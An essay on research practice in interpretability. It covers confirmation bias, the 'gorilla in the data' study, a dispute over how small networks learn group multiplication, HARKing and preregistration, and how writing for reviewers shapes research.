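In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued that people who think of an original explanation become fond of it, as a parent does of a child. They dwell on the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't, until the tentative explanation becomes what he called a ruling theory. An outline could make this happen faster, because an author who sees that a claim lacks evidence will naturally look for an experiment to support it. The researcher studying the end-of-turn marker, for example, could keep adding probes there and never test the neighbouring positions.

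Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, made a related argument in his 2007 essay "The Bottom Line". He imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of one box hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that this box holds the diamond and then fills the space above with arguments. Even good arguments don't make the conclusion more likely to be true, because the arguer would have written the same conclusion whichever box held the diamond. A curious person would examine the boxes before writing a conclusion.

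Like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, a researcher writing an outline starts with the conclusions. But Yudkowsky's point is about how the writer reached the conclusion, and Nanda wants researchers to write down a claim only once experiments have convinced them of it. The comparison becomes fair if researchers would keep the claim whatever the missing experiments showed.

Nanda's main defence is red-teaming. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he tells authors to assume their case has a hole, look for it, and design new experiments to test any weakness they find. Whitesides likewise expects students to change the hypothesis if the data fit another one better.

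These habits help, but they depend on the author wanting to find gaps in the evidence. Nanda himself says that telling people to try harder to be sceptical doesn't work very well, and he estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. In *Principles of scientific research conduct, peer review, and publication*, a journal editor recommends reducing bias by designing experiments to reject the null hypothesis that there is no effect. This may not help either, because the researcher's favourite explanation is rarely the only one that predicts an effect.

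Chamberlin's remedy was to work with several hypotheses at once. In an outline, the author could write the most plausible rival hypothesis beside each claim, and a result that would make them switch to it. If no planned experiment could produce that result, the outline is missing an experiment. A colleague who prefers the rival will probably be better at this than the author.

### What a researcher with a hypothesis can miss

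In *A hypothesis is a liability*, the biologists Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a hypothesis makes people overlook other things in their data. They gave students a made-up dataset with the body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count for each of 1,786 people. They asked one group to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women with a higher BMI took fewer steps, and that men with a higher BMI took more. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data.

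A plot of steps against BMI showed a waving gorilla, but the students could test all three hypotheses without drawing that plot, and many did. Of the 14 students without hypotheses, 9 (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher describe the group without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

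The result is uncertain because only 33 students took part. The p-value was 0.034, which is in the range Nanda distrusts. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the data and found that the results were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. A reader who initially thought both equally likely should still see a 14% chance that there was no effect. Wagenmakers and Gronau found the idea plausible and hoped for a larger experiment.

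In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues argued that the gorilla in the experiment was irrelevant to a study of health data, so missing it wasn't like missing a discovery. They also argued that the researchers had distracted the students much as a magician would. They denied that anyone can explore data without a hypothesis, because even a hunch about what might be interesting is a kind of hypothesis. In *Data bias* (2021), they added that data become meaningful only in response to someone's questions.

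Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that the distraction was deliberate, since they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract people. The gorilla was there only to show whether students had plotted the data. They also thought their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover almost any thought. Their reply seems a good answer to the charge of misdirection, but students given hypotheses by a teacher may not behave like researchers who have spent months forming their own. Expertise may not prevent such oversights, though. Felin and colleagues mention a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule.

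Nanda replies that researchers should explore before testing anything and keep exploring after they find the first plausible hypothesis. This advice is more useful at the beginning of a project than in the last month, when the researcher has a list of claims and little reason to look at anything else. An easy precaution is to plot the raw data and read some random examples each time the outline changes.

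Having a hypothesis doesn't always prevent discoveries. Yanai and Lercher recall a project on the evolution of *E. coli* in which a colleague assembled data to support one of their hypotheses. In the data, the colleague noticed something they found much more interesting: each of more than 3,000 metabolic innovations had needed at most one transfer of genes from another organism.

### A prediction that fitted for the wrong reason

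Nanda's own mistake is harder to guard against, because he made his prediction before seeing the key evidence. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few conditions. Their main example was the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network received two reorderings, *a* and *b*, and had to output the single reordering, *ab*, that has the same effect as doing both.

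Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. Sam Marks had the core idea of how a network could use this, and Nanda developed the complete algorithm:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into their matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *c* (the reordering that undoes it) and add up the diagonal. The total is largest when *c* is correct.

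The method in the grokking paper is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The evidence looked strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices for *ab* from the activations. Removing that information for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the information about *a* alone and *b* alone made no difference, as expected if the network used the algorithm.

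Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons check whether the answer, *ab*, belongs to certain sets of reorderings, called cosets. Each coset of one type contains all 24 reorderings that put a particular object in a particular position. A neuron adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*, and the two cancel out when *ab* is in its coset. There are 25 cosets of this type, one for each pairing of object and position, and knowing which of them contain *ab* is enough to identify *ab*.

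They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. For example, if the network counts how many cosets *ab* and *c* share, its scores will correlate with the totals in step 3. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number.

A quick experiment could have distinguished the two accounts by plotting, for each neuron, the number it assigns to *a* across all 120 reorderings. Nanda's algorithm requires this number to be some mixture of the entries in a representation's matrices, and most mixtures would give many different values. The coset account predicts only a few values, such as five in one worked example. Stander and colleagues came across this pattern when they drew such a histogram. They then checked 228 networks and found that over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they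 did overall. In most of those neurons, the variation within cosets was close to zero.

They also tried changing the network, whose neurons normally output zero for negative inputs and so discard information. If all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel, using the absolute value of the input should work better. With this change, accuracy was perfect and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that Nanda's algorithm gave no reason to expect.

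But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. They concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, which explains why the neurons show both patterns.

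It also explains why the networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit for the common one needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

As a stricter test, they turned each explanation into a program meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of 100 networks, while their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They claim to understand only about half of the networks and accept that failing to get a guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation.

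Theorists are still working on the question. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks that learn modular addition use approximate cosets, which would connect them with the networks that learn reorderings. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that each neuron in a simplified network learns a single representation (together with its mirror image, where there is one). The proof supports part of what Chughtai, Chan and Nanda saw, but it is for neurons that square their input, so it doesn't show how the original networks combined *a* and *b*.

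Red-teaming is only a partial answer here, because a researcher can't test a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. Nanda accepts that authors sometimes have to move on after a reasonable effort, knowing they may have missed something. An outline could still have helped in two ways. It would have given the claim "the network multiplies the matrices" its own row, where the main evidence would have been that the product appeared in the activations. The original paper had shown explicitly how neurons could multiply the matrices when each is a single number, the one case where Stander's team agreed with it. The outline could also have listed the results that no claim explained, starting with the preference for one representation over another.

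Other researchers eventually found the problem. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

### Passing off an explanation as a prediction

Researchers can look at their results, think of an explanation and write the paper as if they had predicted it. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It misleads readers because a hypothesis designed to fit the data will fit them, so the data don't test it.

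Whitesides recommends revising the outline throughout a project, but an author who saves only the latest version may accidentally present the final hypothesis as the original plan. Yanai and Lercher say that many papers, including their own, turn exploration into a story about testing a hypothesis because editors and reviewers like such stories.

The simplest precaution is to save a dated copy of the outline whenever a claim changes. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda asks authors to track which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which they obtained after. For the main claim, authors can also preregister by recording the hypothesis and the planned test, with a date, before they know the results. New data are often easy to get in interpretability, so a researcher who notices a pattern in one small network can write down the claim, train another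 network with a different random seed, and test the claim there.

Evidence from psychology suggests that committing in advance affects how often papers report support for their hypotheses. In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, a format in which the journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the results are known. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) may account for some of the gap, but so may journals' reluctance to publish negative results, and authors may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

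AI agents can search for patterns much faster than people, which gives them more chances to make the same mistake. *InsightChain* (2026) includes a set of prompts for a data-analysis system that instruct the model to find the most striking pattern in a dataset, turn it into a hypothesis, test it and put the finding in a chart title. The prompts require an effect size, possible confounders and a nuanced conclusion, but not fresh data. If the model tests the pattern on the same data it used to find it, the p-value will make the result look more convincing than it is.

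*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) avoids this by giving each AI agent the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate at the start. The agent must say whether its analysis supports the hypothesis, and inconclusive evidence counts as "not supported". But the agent can still choose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical method to use. Someone who ran many agents this way could report only the answer they liked, so a preregistration should specify the analysis as well as the hypothesis.

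Keeping records helps researchers be honest about what they predicted, but it doesn't make their predictions true. Nanda could have preregistered his algorithm for groups, and many of the planned tests would have come out as he expected. When an experiment takes ten minutes, a researcher can also easily cheat by running it before preregistering it. For most interpretability projects, dated outlines will mainly help honest people remember what they used to think.

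### Writing for reviewers from the start

Nanda himself worries that researchers who start a paper early will choose questions and evidence to please reviewers. He thinks the usual idea of novelty encourages ambitious but shaky claims. A careful replication or a negative result can teach the field more, but many reviewers are less interested in it. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In an experiment Nanda cites from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, two sets of reviewers judged the same papers and often disagreed.

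He advises the people he supervises to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, and to work out how to make the paper conference-friendly only near the end. If this makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo the changes before posting it publicly. He acknowledges that he needs publications less than many of his readers do, since a first or second paper at a top conference could meaningfully help their careers.

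This works well for presentation, because an author can rewrite an introduction or move a result to an appendix in the last week without changing what they found. It helps much less with the choice of question, which they made months earlier. Nanda's advice that beginners pick projects with an obvious narrative may also steer them towards questions reviewers like. Someone who needs to learn how to finish a paper can reasonably accept that drawback.

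The outline can be a list of what the researcher believes and why, rather than a pitch to reviewers. Some of what reviewers want, such as strong baselines and tests on more models, is good evidence anyway. If the researcher plans an experiment only because a reviewer might ask for it, they can label it that way in the outline and run it last. Then if time runs out, they will already have tested the main claims.
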